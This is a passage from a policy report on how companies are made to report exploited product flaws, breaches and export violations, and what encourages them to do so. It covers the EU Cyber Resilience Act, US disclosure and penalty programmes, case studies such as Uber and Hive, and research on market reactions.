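The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (text on EUR-Lex) covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to report any "actively exploited vulnerability" they become aware of, meaning a flaw that, according to reliable evidence, a malicious actor has used in a system without the owner's permission. If criminals use a flaw in a home router to spy on its owners, the router's maker must report it once it learns of this, even if no one has broken into the maker's own network.

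The manufacturer must also report severe incidents that affect its product's security, such as an intruder getting into the company's development systems and adding malicious code to an update.

For an exploited flaw, the company reports in three steps:

1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware, it sends an early warning and lists the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
2. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it describes the product, the flaw and the attack in general terms, with any steps that it has taken or that users can take. It also indicates how sensitive the information is.
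3. Within 14 days of a fix becoming available, it reports how serious the flaw was, what the fix does, and whatever it knows about who exploited the flaw.

After a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notice.

The regulation requires manufacturers to say who the attacker was only in the last step of reporting, and only if they have that information. Its main purpose is to get flaws fixed. A government that wanted to know which hostile state had exploited a product would find out late, if at all.

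Companies file through a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national computer security incident response team, usually in the country where the company makes its security decisions. A manufacturer with no main establishment in the EU follows a fixed order to pick the country, starting with the one where its authorised representative is based and ending with the one where it has the most users. The national team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. One report covers the whole corporate group, and an employee can file before the national team has verified that they represent the company, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

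Sending details of an unpatched flaw to many agencies is risky because a leak would help other attackers. The national team can therefore delay forwarding a report for security reasons. In particularly exceptional cases, such as when an attack is confined to one country or sharing the details would create an imminent danger, even ENISA receives only an outline at first.

The manufacturer must also warn affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the national team can warn them. After a severe incident, the team can inform the public or order the company to. A company therefore can't assume its report will stay private.

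### What starts the clock

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that the European Commission's July 2026 guidance ties the meaning of "becoming aware" to existing rules on data breaches. Under those rules, an organisation has a short time to investigate, and is aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has happened. If a researcher emails a manufacturer on Monday to say that criminals are exploiting its router, and engineers who began work promptly confirm it on Wednesday morning, the early warning is due on Thursday morning.

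The duty covers products that were already on the market, and it continues after the manufacturer stops supporting them. But the manufacturer doesn't have to search its old products for exploited flaws, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*. It also doesn't have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026.

Companies that must report only what they know about have a reason not to look, as with the environmental audits discussed earlier. The regulation reduces this problem in two ways. From December 2027, manufacturers must test their products regularly and provide an address where outsiders can report flaws. If somebody else tells the authorities about an exploited flaw, the national team must inform the manufacturer, which then can't claim ignorance. This second route isn't fully working yet, because ENISA's website doesn't accept voluntary reports.

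### What silence and reporting cost a manufacturer

A manufacturer that fails to report can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies above €600 million of turnover, so a company with €10 billion risks a fine of up to €250 million. Suppose reporting would cost a smaller company €300,000 in legal fees and lost business. If the fine for not reporting would be the full €15 million, reporting is cheaper whenever the chance of detection is above 2%. Actual fines will probably be lower, which raises that threshold, but detection is also likely because an exploited product has victims and security researchers often investigate how the attackers got in.

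The protection for companies that report is much weaker than under CIRCIA. The "mere act" of notifying can't increase a company's liability, but the company remains liable for whatever the report reveals. The national team must give the authorities that enforce the regulation the information they need to do so. Those authorities can then ask whether the product met the regulation's security requirements, and a breach of those requirements carries the same maximum fine as failing to report. The liability clause doesn't bar them from using the report as a lead or as evidence.

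The regulation also lets consumer organisations bring collective actions over infringements. Officials must protect trade secrets and source code, but the regulation has no blanket exemption for reports like the one in CIRCIA.

A company with a defective product is therefore partly a victim and partly a suspect. The regulation lists factors for setting a fine, including the gravity of the infringement and the size of the company, but self-reporting is not among them. Authorities must consider all relevant circumstances, so they could still reduce a fine for self-reporting, but a company can't calculate the reduction in advance the way Bosch could with BIS's table.

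Only the regulation's reporting duty and its rules on bodies that certify products apply before 11 December 2027. Read literally, this timetable postpones both the fines and the liability clause, so for 15 months manufacturers must report without facing the regulation's fines or having its liability protection. ENISA reads the timetable literally for organisations that maintain open-source software, saying their reporting duty starts in December 2027.

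It is too early to know whether manufacturers are complying. The Commission must assess the reporting website by September 2028, and ENISA's first report on trends is due by the same month.

### How close a match it is

The European duty is the closest existing law to a requirement that companies report the exploitation of their products, but it has two gaps. The first is that the regulation usually doesn't cover software that a company runs on its own computers and users reach over the internet, according to Orrick. An AI model that people use through a web browser would therefore normally be exempt. The regulation does cover programs that users install, along with any remote processing that the manufacturer provides and the program needs to work, so an AI developer's downloadable app may be covered even if the model runs elsewhere.

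The second gap matters more for prohibited users. The duty depends on whether someone exploited a security flaw, regardless of who they are. A sanctioned army that buys a drone controller through a middleman and uses it as designed has exploited no flaw, so the maker has nothing to report under this law. A fraudster who opens an ordinary account and asks an AI model for persuasive emails hasn't exploited one either. A jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards, is harder to classify because it defeats a protection but may not break into anyone's system.

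### A discount for contractors

Cybersecurity law does offer lower penalties for self-reporting when the company itself has done something wrong. Since October 2021 the Justice Department has used the False Claims Act against contractors that fail to provide the security they promised the government. A contractor can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. A breach report can start such a case, because the agency may then ask whether the contractor had the safeguards it was paid for.

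Under 2019 guidelines, the department reduces what a contractor pays if the contractor discloses the problem, cooperates and fixes it. The government must still recover its full loss, including interest and the cost of the investigation.

Verizon received this credit in September 2023. Its business division had sold federal agencies a secure internet connection that didn't fully meet three security requirements. Verizon reported the problem in writing, investigated it and made repairs. It paid $4.09 million, of which about $2.73 million was restitution, or one and a half times the loss instead of up to three times. Leaving out legal costs and per-claim penalties, disclosure was cheaper than staying silent if the chance of detection was above 50%, assuming Verizon would otherwise have paid triple damages. If it would have settled for double damages, which is common, the threshold was 75%.

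The case of Aero Turbine, which maintains military aircraft engines, is closer to the subject of prohibited users. Aero Turbine and its private-equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, gave a software company in Egypt files containing sensitive defence information that the software company's staff weren't authorised to see. The two firms disclosed this and paid $1.75 million in July 2025.

MORSECORP, another defence contractor, paid $4.6 million in March 2025 to settle a case that a whistleblower started. That is more than Verizon paid, but the contracts and failings differed, so the difference doesn't measure the value of disclosure.

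### Silence at Uber

In November 2016 hackers told Uber that they had stolen data on about 57 million of its customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified ten days earlier to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, which was investigating a previous breach. Sullivan didn't tell the FTC about the new breach. He arranged for Uber to pay the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for finding security flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

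New managers made the breach public a year later. Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle claims by all 50 states and the District of Columbia, whose laws require companies to notify people when thieves take certain personal data. In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of concealing a felony. Prosecutors asked for 15 months in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. An appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

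Prosecutors had agreed in July 2022 not to charge Uber, partly because its new managers had disclosed the breach and cooperated. As in the bribery cases, they prosecuted an individual but not the company.

Sullivan's crimes depended on an open federal investigation and on active steps to hide a felony, so a security chief who simply tells nobody about a breach may have committed neither crime. But the case does change the incentives of the person who decides whether to report. The sales director in the earlier example gained almost nothing from a report and risked her job. A security chief in Sullivan's position risks a criminal record by staying quiet, while the savings from silence go to shareholders.

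### Overlapping duties

Suppose a listed American software company learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that hackers have exploited its product in Europe and stolen personal data from its own servers. It must send a European early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, then a fuller European notice and a report to a data-protection authority by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If CIRCIA covers the company, it will also have to report to CISA by 9 a.m. on Thursday once the rule applies. If it decides on Wednesday that the attack is material, it must file with the SEC by the following Tuesday. State laws may require it to send letters to the people affected.

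Companies complain that reporting takes staff away from stopping the attack. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal reporting requirements in force, run by 22 agencies. An energy or water company can owe several of those reports for one incident, each with its own deadline and definitions. A panel at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body, heard this again in 2026, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*.

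The complaint about the reporting burden is strongest for the first day or two, when the same few engineers both know the facts and have to contain the attack. It is a weaker argument against reporting at all, because the European early warning requires very little information and lawyers can draft much of the rest. Differing definitions are probably a bigger burden than the number of forms, because the company has to decide several times, on incomplete facts, whether the incident counts. Companies also have a reason to exaggerate the burden, since many would prefer narrower duties.

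Governments have started to align these reporting duties. Rules due soon will give federal contractors that handle sensitive information 72 hours to report a breach, up from the eight hours proposed in 2025, according to Starks's *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (2026). Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, has said that officials have given a lot of attention to fitting the CIRCIA rule to existing requirements (Federal News Network, 2026). CIRCIA also excuses a company from reporting to CISA if it gives another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share it with CISA.

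In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single website, run by ENISA, for reports under several EU laws. The Cyber Resilience Act's website already replaces separate reports to each country, but only for reports under that law. Data-protection and network-security laws still impose their own reporting duties, and an AI product may also fall under the incident rules of the EU's AI Act.

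Letting one report meet two requirements can weaken the protection that encourages companies to be frank. CIRCIA's bar on regulatory use doesn't apply if a regulator expressly accepts the report to CISA in place of one it requires. The company then files one report instead of two, but the regulator can use everything in it.

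## What a report does to a firm's reputation

Reporting may also damage a firm's reputation, a loss the earlier calculations counted among the "other costs of reporting". Publicity may lead customers, suppliers and lenders to leave or demand better terms, and investors to sell their shares. It may also lead people to trust the firm more because it came forward. Investors sell partly because they expect customers to leave, so adding lost sales to lost share value would count some of the same loss twice.

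### Reports the public never sees

A report that stays confidential has none of these effects. CIRCIA reports and technical details shared under the 2015 Act stay confidential, and voluntary disclosures to BIS or OFAC usually do too, unless the agency later publishes a penalty. SEC filings and the Justice Department's declinations are public.

A firm that reports to BIS should allow for some chance of publicity, because confidentiality can fail, as it did with TSMC's notice to the Commerce Department. If the report stays confidential, the firm gets no public credit for it, so its only reward is whatever leniency the agency offers.

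### Harm to customers and harm to strangers

Economists usually measure reputational damage with an event study. They estimate how a company's share price would have moved given the rest of the market, and attribute any difference around the day of the news to the news itself. This works badly when the news comes out in stages, as it does in the United States, where an investigation, a charge, a fine and a lawsuit may each move the price.

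Britain offered a cleaner test until about 2011, because the Financial Services Authority and the London Stock Exchange normally announced a case only when it was over and gave the size of the fine in the same statement. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, started with all 341 announcements from 2001 to January 2011. They dropped cases about individuals and unlisted companies, which left 83. They then removed cases where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown, or something else might have moved the shares, which left 40.

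They subtracted the fine and any compensation from the fall in the company's market value and treated the rest as reputational loss. All figures are percentages of market value.

| | All 40 cases | Harm to customers or investors (26) | Harm to third parties (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share price over three days | −1.68% | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.15% | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.12% | 0.18% | None |
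| Change left after fine and compensation | −1.41% | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The average reputational loss was about nine times the average fine. (The paper's conclusion gives nine times the fine and compensation together, but its averages put that ratio at about five.) All of the loss came from cases in which the company had harmed people it dealt with, for example by misselling financial products. Companies that harmed outsiders paid larger fines, yet their shares rose slightly, which could easily be chance, or investors' relief that the regulator had found nothing worse.

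The remainder might reflect lost profit from the forbidden business instead of lost trust. To test this, Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that had clearly been profitable with misconduct that had not, and found no difference in the losses.

The third-party group included firms that had failed to guard against money laundering by their clients, which is similar to letting in a prohibited user through weak checks. But there were only 14 cases, and many of the companies were very large, which matters because larger companies lost proportionally less. The American bribery studies similarly found that companies charged only with bribery lost little beyond their fines and legal costs.

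If a restricted army buys chips through a front company, the people it harms are not the chipmaker's customers, who still get good chips. The chipmaker should therefore lose little from the publicity if it reports the sale. But it would also lose little if someone else exposed the sale, so the market gives it no reason to report. The decision depends almost entirely on the law. Armour and his co-authors drew a similar conclusion in a VoxEU column, arguing that penalties should be much greater for wrongs against third parties.

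When criminals exploit a flaw in a router to spy on its owners, the victims are the manufacturer's own customers, who can buy another brand next time. A user of an AI product could also harm the developer's other customers by stealing their data, or could harm outsiders by defrauding them.

Customers may also dislike a firm for passing information about its users to the government, even if the firm has done nothing wrong. These studies don't measure that effect. For a firm that sells privacy or serves foreign governments, it could matter more than any embarrassment about the prohibited user.

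### Cyberattacks that companies hid

Before the 2023 rule, SEC guidance already called for listed companies to disclose material cyberattacks, but some did not. Amir, Levi and Livne (2018), in *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, compared the attacks that companies disclosed with those they hid, using 276 attacks on 156 American listed companies between 2010 and 2015.

An attack counted as withheld if an outsider revealed it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it. The evidence for what companies knew was the dates they later gave. Target, for example, confirmed the theft of card details from 40 million customers only after third parties had discovered it. There were 47 withheld attacks and 143 disclosed ones. In the other 86 cases, an outsider revealed the attack and the company called it immaterial or ignored the report.

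In the three days around the news, shares fell by an average of 0.33% after a disclosed attack and 1.47% after a withheld one. Over 30 trading days, they fell by 0.72% and 3.56%. The falls after disclosed attacks were too small to distinguish from zero.

One explanation is that companies hid the worse attacks. Withheld attacks scored 4.9 out of 10 on a severity index, compared with 4.3 for disclosed ones. Companies' own estimates of the damage were about three times as high for withheld attacks, though only 32 companies gave estimates and the difference could be due to chance. Companies that hid attacks also had fewer financial analysts following them and more weaknesses in their internal controls.

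### The 40% estimate

Amir and colleagues also estimated how suspicious investors have to be before managers disclose. They used a model that the accounting theorist Ronald Dye published in 1985. Investors know that a silent company may be hiding an attack, so they value its shares slightly lower. The reduction equals the probability that the company is hiding an attack, multiplied by the average loss from hidden attacks. A manager who wants a high share price discloses an attack only if disclosure would cost less than this reduction. At the point where the manager is indifferent, the two are equal, so:

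probability of concealment = loss from the worst attack disclosed ÷ average loss from hidden attacks

If the hidden attacks that came to light are typical, the average loss from hidden attacks is 3.56%. Losses from disclosed attacks average 0.72%. If they are spread evenly between zero and the manager's cut-off, the largest loss a manager would disclose, then the cut-off is twice that average, or 1.44%. Dividing 1.44 by 3.56 gives 40%. On this estimate, managers disclose when investors already see a 40% chance that the company is hiding an attack.

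The exact figure of 40% deserves little weight. It becomes 45% with the three-day price changes and 69% with the companies' own damage estimates, and it could be as low as 20% if losses aren't evenly spread. Investors are also unlikely to have thought that a typical company that had disclosed no attack had a 40% chance of hiding one, since listed companies disclosed only about 300 attacks in six years. The model also assumes that nobody discovers hidden attacks, even though somebody discovered all the ones in the data.

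Managers seem to disclose small problems and hide large ones. If that holds for prohibited users, a voluntary system would receive reports of minor cases but miss serious ones. Amir and colleagues advised regulators to consider stricter disclosure requirements if they want investors to hear about attacks.

### What newer studies add

Researchers have since disagreed about whether cyberattacks hurt share prices at all. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, studied attacks reported on newswires between 2012 and 2022 and found an average fall of 0.89%, which was significant by the usual statistical tests. But attacked companies tend to be similar, so their shares move together, and attacks also make prices more volatile. Both can make a chance result look significant, and once the researchers corrected for them, the overall effect was no longer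 distinguishable from zero.

Shares fell by 1.3% after data breaches and by 5.2% after attacks on health companies, while ransomware had no clear effect. This fits the British pattern, because data breaches harm customers, while ransomware mainly harms the company.

Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali (2025), in *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News*, found a larger effect in 776 incidents at American companies over the same years. The average company lost $309 million in market value on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Losses were greater when influential outlets such as CNN or the *Financial Times* covered the attack. Maréchal and colleagues found that it made no difference whether Reuters, Twitter or another source broke the story. The findings are compatible because the first outlet to report an attack may not be an influential one. Influential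 outlets may also choose to cover the worst attacks, in which case the damage rather than the coverage lowers the share price.

A small company may have more to fear from publicity than a large one. Block (2025), in *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents*, examined 54 cybersecurity incident filings under the SEC's 2023 rule. Share prices fell by 3.07% on average between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell by 7.49%, while shares in larger companies rose by 0.43%. These figures are rough because Block did not subtract the movement of the wider market and the filings came from only 36 companies.

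The damage may also show up more clearly in a company's accounts than in its share price. *How do cyber attacks impact corporate balance sheets and income statements?* (Mutallimov, Etgar Itzhaki and Moore, 2026) matches 338 attacks with similar companies that had not suffered one and follows their accounts for a year. Attacked companies spent more, owed more and earned less. After data breaches they borrowed and invested in repairs, while ransomware disrupted their business and cut their earnings.

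The evidence on lost customers is mixed. Maréchal and colleagues cite research in which banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales after a breach. Mutallimov and colleagues cite one study that found a significant effect on revenue and another that found no clear effect on sales or market share.

### Does the market punish the attack or the report?

When a company announces an attack and its shares fall, investors may be reacting to the damage, to the discovery that its security was poor, or to how it handled the news. Much of the damage would reduce profits even if nobody heard about the attack. To isolate the effect of the report, researchers would need to compare similar attacks that companies disclosed or hid at random. But companies choose which attacks to disclose, and Amir and colleagues' results suggest that they base the choice on how bad the attack was.

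Those three authors tried two ways around this problem. They first compared companies that had put a figure on the damage. Allowing for that figure, shares fell about 1.5 percentage points more over three days after an attack the company had withheld than after one it had disclosed. This looks like a penalty for concealment, but only 38 companies had given a figure.

They then used differences in state law, since some states require companies to notify the state attorney general about certain breaches. Companies incorporated in those states hid 11.8% of their attacks, compared with 19.0% for companies incorporated elsewhere. If the law changes how often companies disclose but not how bad the attacks are, comparing the two groups shows the effect of concealment alone. The penalty disappeared under this method. In the three-day figures, concealment seemed to raise the share price by about 20%,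 which is not believable and suggests that the method was too weak to answer the question. State breach laws also generally protect a state's residents wherever the company is incorporated, so the state of incorporation may have had little effect on what a company had to disclose.

A firm has much more reason to report an attack if the market penalizes concealment. If publicity about the attack would cut the share price by 1%, and being caught hiding it would cut the price by another 1.5%, reporting is better for the share price when the chance of detection is above 40%. If publicity would cut the price by 5%, that threshold rises to 77%. Without a penalty for concealment, silence is always better for the share price unless exposure is certain.

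Companies have less choice when the law requires them to disclose attacks, but they still have some, because they decide whether an attack is material. According to Greenberg Traurig's *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends* (2025), 41 companies had reported attacks since April 2024, and only 15 used the mandatory heading. Falls in share price after mandatory filings therefore mostly reflect attacks that the companies considered serious.

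Companies can also choose which day to disclose a leak. Research described in SoS-VO's *How Companies Time Data Leak Disclosures* covered more than 8,000 leaks at American listed companies between 2008 and 2018, and found that companies were significantly more likely to disclose them on days when other news dominated the headlines. Some of the small price effects in other studies may therefore reflect how well companies kept the news from getting attention. HKU Business School's *Timely Cybersecurity Disclosure and Information Manipulation* raises a related worry that tight deadlines give companies a reason to manipulate information about an attack so they can disclose it later.

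### Is candour rewarded?

Nanyang Technological University's *When a Data Breach Hits, Speed Matters More Than Ever* (2026) describes a study of 485 breach announcements by American listed companies between 2005 and 2018. Companies that took longer to announce a breach had higher firm-specific risk, meaning swings in the share price that the wider market doesn't explain. Good press about security improvements in the following six months lowered that risk, especially when the company had announced the breach quickly.

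This evidence doesn't establish that honesty benefits a firm. A well-run company probably detects a breach sooner, announces it sooner and has less volatile shares anyway. Lower volatility also doesn't necessarily mean that the shares are worth more.

Research on car recalls suggests that any reward for self-reporting comes late. According to Texas A&M University (2017), Liu and Shankar's study of recalls between 2005 and 2015 found that voluntary recalls raised carmakers' long-term returns but lowered their short-term returns. A manager whose bonus depends on this year's share price would therefore have reason to wait for the regulator to order a recall.

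When a flaw in a software maker's product becomes public, the maker's share price falls by about the same amount whether the maker or an outsider found it, but it falls further if no fix is ready. Software makers therefore have more reason to finish a fix before announcing a flaw than to announce it before anyone else does, which helps explain why a 24-hour reporting deadline is unpopular.

### Companies that profit from publishing threats

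A security company advertises its skill when it reports on attackers who hit somebody else. The report shows that its researchers can find what others miss, and it carries no fine and little risk of losing customers. TechInsights, which sells analyses of chips, was in a similar position when it found the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor. The discovery showed off its product, while TSMC had a legal problem to manage.

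A security company can even benefit from reporting its own breach. In December 2020 the American firm FireEye announced that hackers had stolen its tools for testing clients' defences, and its shares dropped sharply. While investigating the theft, it uncovered the SolarWinds attack, and within weeks its shares were well above their earlier price. The investigation demonstrated the skills FireEye sells, an advantage few other companies would have.

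The same commercial interest affects figures about the damage. The German technology site heise online reported a survey by the data security vendor Cohesity in which 68% of listed companies said that a serious attack had noticeably affected their share price, far more than the academic studies suggest. Part of the reason is that the survey counted an attack as serious only if it had measurable effects, such as on finances or reputation, so harmless attacks could not lower the percentage.

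*The Sustained Negative Impacts of Cyber Incidents on Shareholder Value* (2026), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, needs similar caution. In it, the advisory firm ISS, which sells cyber-risk ratings, found that attacked companies were nearly 4.9% behind after 250 trading days, and it recommended measuring cyber risk continuously. The finding may be right, but other events during that year could have contributed to the gap.

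Commercial interest also affects which threats security companies publicize. They have good reason to write about sophisticated state hackers and about attacks their own products stopped. They have less reason to write about attacks their products missed, crude frauds any buyer could have prevented, or victims too poor to become clients. They may also hesitate to expose hackers who work for a government that buys from them.

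Victims' names are often missing too. The database that Amir and colleagues used draws on paid investigations by Verizon and on some 70 other organisations. It leaves most victims anonymous, partly to protect their privacy, and clients might not share the details otherwise. A government that relied on such reports would learn a lot about attackers' methods but much less about which companies' products they had exploited.

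## How often firms report, and what raises the rate

The disclosure rate is the share of reportable events that firms report. An agency can count the reports it receives, but to calculate the rate it would also have to count the events that nobody told it about. Security companies learn of attacks that the victims never reported, and banks and journalists learn of unreported prohibited sales, but each sees only part of what happened.

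### Why a count of reports is not a rate

Suppose BIS receives 300 disclosures in a year and finds another 100 violations itself. Firms reported three-quarters of the violations it knows about. If 600 more went undetected, the disclosure rate is only 30%. Suppose new export controls then push the number of violations from 1,000 to 1,500 the next year, and disclosures rise to 360. BIS can announce a 20% increase in disclosures, although the disclosure rate has fallen to 24%.

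A low rate can also mean either that firms choose not to report violations or that they don't notice them. Bosch's American export-controls team had only two employees when Bosch sold to Huawei, according to BIS's account, which Holland & Knight summarise. Other companies had asked Bosch or its subsidiary whether the rule that extends American controls to some foreign-made goods might apply. A discount for reporting could not have persuaded Bosch until it understood what those questions meant.

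Researchers have four ways to estimate the missing number:

- Offenders' records. A criminal gang or front company usually knows everyone it has exploited, whether or not they told the police. Investigators who seize its files can check how many did.
- Surveys. Firms may admit anonymously to things they would never tell an agency, but they can only describe violations they noticed.
- Audits. An agency can inspect a random sample of firms and see how many of the violations it finds were already in its files. BIS made 1,786 visits in fiscal year 2025 to check on goods after shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Those visits would support an estimate only if BIS picked the shipments at random, and an agency hunting for smugglers has little reason to do that.
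- Comparing cases by how they came to light. If outside tips lead BIS to 50 violations and the firms had already disclosed ten of them, the disclosure rate is about 20%. This works only if tipsters are as likely to notice the violations that firms disclose as the ones they hide.

### What the agencies have counted

Published figures are patchy. The longest series comes from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose Audit Policy has reduced or waived penalties since 1995 for firms that find, report and fix their own violations.

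| Programme | Period | Published figure |
|---|---|---|
| EPA Audit Policy | 1997–2003 | Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations |
| EPA Audit Policy | 2005 | About 1,500 facilities disclosed violations |
| BIS, all disclosures | June 2022 to April 2023 | No material change |
| BIS, disclosures of serious violations | Fiscal year 2023 | 80% more than in 2022 |
| BIS, tips about other firms | Fiscal year 2023 | 33% more than in 2022 |
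| Justice Department, Fraud Section | 2025 | Three declinations, in line with the previous few years |

The Justice Department's figure counts rewards, not reports, so it leaves out companies that came forward but failed one of the tests. The National Security Division's declinations leave out the same kind of company. Linklaters' *The DOJ's National Security Division demonstrates continued willingness to issue declinations* describes declinations announced about a year apart under the division's March 2024 policy. OFAC's penalty notices record whether each firm disclosed, but they omit disclosures that ended without a penalty.

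The EPA's figures allow a rough guess at how often firms report violations. In 2005 the agency regulated about 1.1 million facilities and inspected or evaluated 21,000 of them. If only one facility in 20 had a violation to report that year, the 1,500 that came forward were under 3% of those that could have. The true share of violators is unknown, but it would have to be very small for the disclosure rate to be reasonably high.

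The EPA's yearly totals rose until 2002, dropped in 2003, peaked in 2005 and then fell substantially for two years, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Is EPA's Get Out of Jail Free Program Working?* The discount was available throughout, so something else must have driven most of the swings.

### What followed the BIS changes

BIS changed its disclosure policy by memorandum in June 2022, April 2023 and January 2024, and put the changes into its regulations in September 2024, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Amends Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process and Penalty Guidelines* (2024). The first memorandum created the fast track for minor violations, but this apparently did not bring in more reports. Ten months later, Axelrod wrote that the number of disclosures had not materially changed, according to the Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *Axelrod Clarifies Self-Disclosure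 Policy*.

The April 2023 memorandum added the threat to count a firm's silence against it. The Volkov Law Group's *Commerce Department Updated its Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy for Export Controls Violations* says Axelrod later reported that BIS had received 80% more disclosures of serious violations in fiscal year 2023 than in the year before. The increase fits the theory that firms disclose more when an agency raises the penalty for silence, but there are several reasons to doubt that the threat caused all of it.

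The first is timing. Fiscal year 2023 began in October 2022, so it was more than half over when the memorandum came out. If serious disclosures had stayed at the 2022 pace until then, the pace would have had to nearly triple afterwards to produce an 80% rise over the full year. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the rise had already begun.

Exporters also had more rules to follow. The United States greatly expanded its export controls on Russia in February 2022 and on chips for China that October. Many exporters were then checking their sales for the first time in years, so disclosures would have risen even if firms had reported the same share of violations as before.

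Some of the increase may also be relabelling. Firms started sorting their violations into minor and significant ones in June 2022, when fiscal year 2022 was mostly over. After April 2023, cautious lawyers had a good reason to classify borderline cases as significant. Relabelling would also explain how significant disclosures could rise while the total stayed flat. The importance of an 80% rise also depends on the starting number, since it would add 40 disclosures to a base of 50 but 400 to a base of 500.

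BIS's annual report for fiscal year 2025 does not give the number of disclosures, so nobody outside the agency can tell whether the increase lasted after the new penalty table and the rise in fines.

### A gang's list of its victims

The best estimate of a disclosure rate comes from offenders' records. The criminal group Hive supplied ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, to other criminals who carried out the attacks and kept 80% of each ransom. In July 2022 FBI agents secretly got into Hive's control panel, where they could see whom the group was attacking and copy the keys that unlocked the files. They kept this access for seven months before seizing Hive's servers.

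Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said that only about 20% of Hive's victims had reported anything to law enforcement (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023). Former agents and officials told reporters that this was much higher than they had expected (Axios, *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks*, 2023).

Wray didn't explain how the FBI had calculated the 20% figure. According to The Record's *We hacked the hackers*, Hive had targeted about 1,500 victims in more than 80 countries since June 2021, and the FBI gave decryption keys to more than 300 victims that were under attack during its operation and to over 1,000 earlier victims. If the 20% refers to the 300, there were about 60 reports, and if it refers to everyone Hive attacked, there were about 300.

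The estimate could be too low or too high. It covers victims worldwide (Kochman, 2023, *Ransomware Takedown Adds Fuel To Gov't Disclosure Push*), and the FBI may not have heard about every report to a foreign police force. But Hive often attacked hospitals and schools, and Austin Berglas, a former FBI agent, told Axios that critical infrastructure had become much better at calling the FBI because officials had spent years courting it. Ordinary companies may well report less.

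Penalties explain little of this silence, since most of the victims had presumably broken no law. According to Axios, victims feared that agents would demand too much access to their networks, that lawsuits would name them, or that the attackers would leak their data. In a 2021 survey by the security firm Talion, about 45% of cybersecurity professionals thought that calling the police would slow down recovery. Some victims don't think of reporting at all, and Berglas compared them to people whose house is burning.

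Reporting to the FBI would have saved victims money. A decryption key spared a Texas school district a $5 million ransom, and the operation prevented about $130 million in payments, or roughly $430,000 for each victim under attack at the time. But the FBI had to hide its access from Hive, so victims couldn't know about this benefit. They might instead have known about a discouraging case from 2021, when the FBI reportedly held a key for nearly three weeks while hundreds of organisations were locked out of their files. The 20% reporting rate is therefore closer to a measure of how often victims report when they see no reward than a test of whether rewards work.

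All of Hive's victims whose files were locked knew about the attack, but a chipmaker fooled by a front company may never find out. If manufacturers noticed half of such sales and reported 20% of the ones they noticed, the authorities would learn of one sale in ten. Manufacturers that have broken the law can reduce their penalties by reporting, an incentive Hive's victims didn't have, so they might report more often. Investigators could measure the overall reporting rate directly by seizing a front company's purchase records and counting how many of its suppliers had reported it.

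Listed companies may disclose more often than Hive's victims did. In Amir and colleagues' data, companies withheld a quarter of the cyberattacks that could be clearly classified as disclosed or withheld. The real share must be higher because the data leave out attacks that nobody discovered.

### What makes polluters confess

The Hive case shows how few victims reported, but not what would have led more of them to report. The best evidence on that comes from the EPA's Audit Policy, because researchers can match its records with the agency's inspections and penalties.

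To qualify for a reduced penalty from the EPA, a facility has to disclose its violation promptly, correct it and take steps to prevent another. The EPA also gives what *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) calls a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. Repeat violations and those that caused serious harm don't qualify. Many disclosures concern paperwork, such as a missing report on toxic emissions, but some concern illegal shipments of hazardous waste or missing pollution controls.

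In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) compiled a comprehensive dataset on the policy to see how enforcement affects the decision to report. An earlier draft, *Turning Themselves In*, reports that facilities were more likely to disclose if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if an EPA initiative had singled them out for closer scrutiny.

Those initiatives work by warning firms before inspectors arrive. In a letter to small steel mills, the EPA invited them to audit themselves and report "before EPA and authorized states begin increased inspections". A mill that received the letter was offered the same discount as every other facility in the country, but the letter raised the mill's estimate of its chance of being caught.

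The EPA doesn't inspect facilities at random. It presumably picks those it suspects, and these may have more violations to report. An inspection may also teach managers about rules they were breaking, so that they report because they know more and not because they are afraid. Both explanations fit the results, though in the second case the inspection still caused the report.

In *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment*, however, Stretesky (2006) found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure under the EPA's self-disclosure policy. He compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that had not used it but had been caught breaking environmental law. He concluded that the EPA could do relatively little to encourage disclosure.

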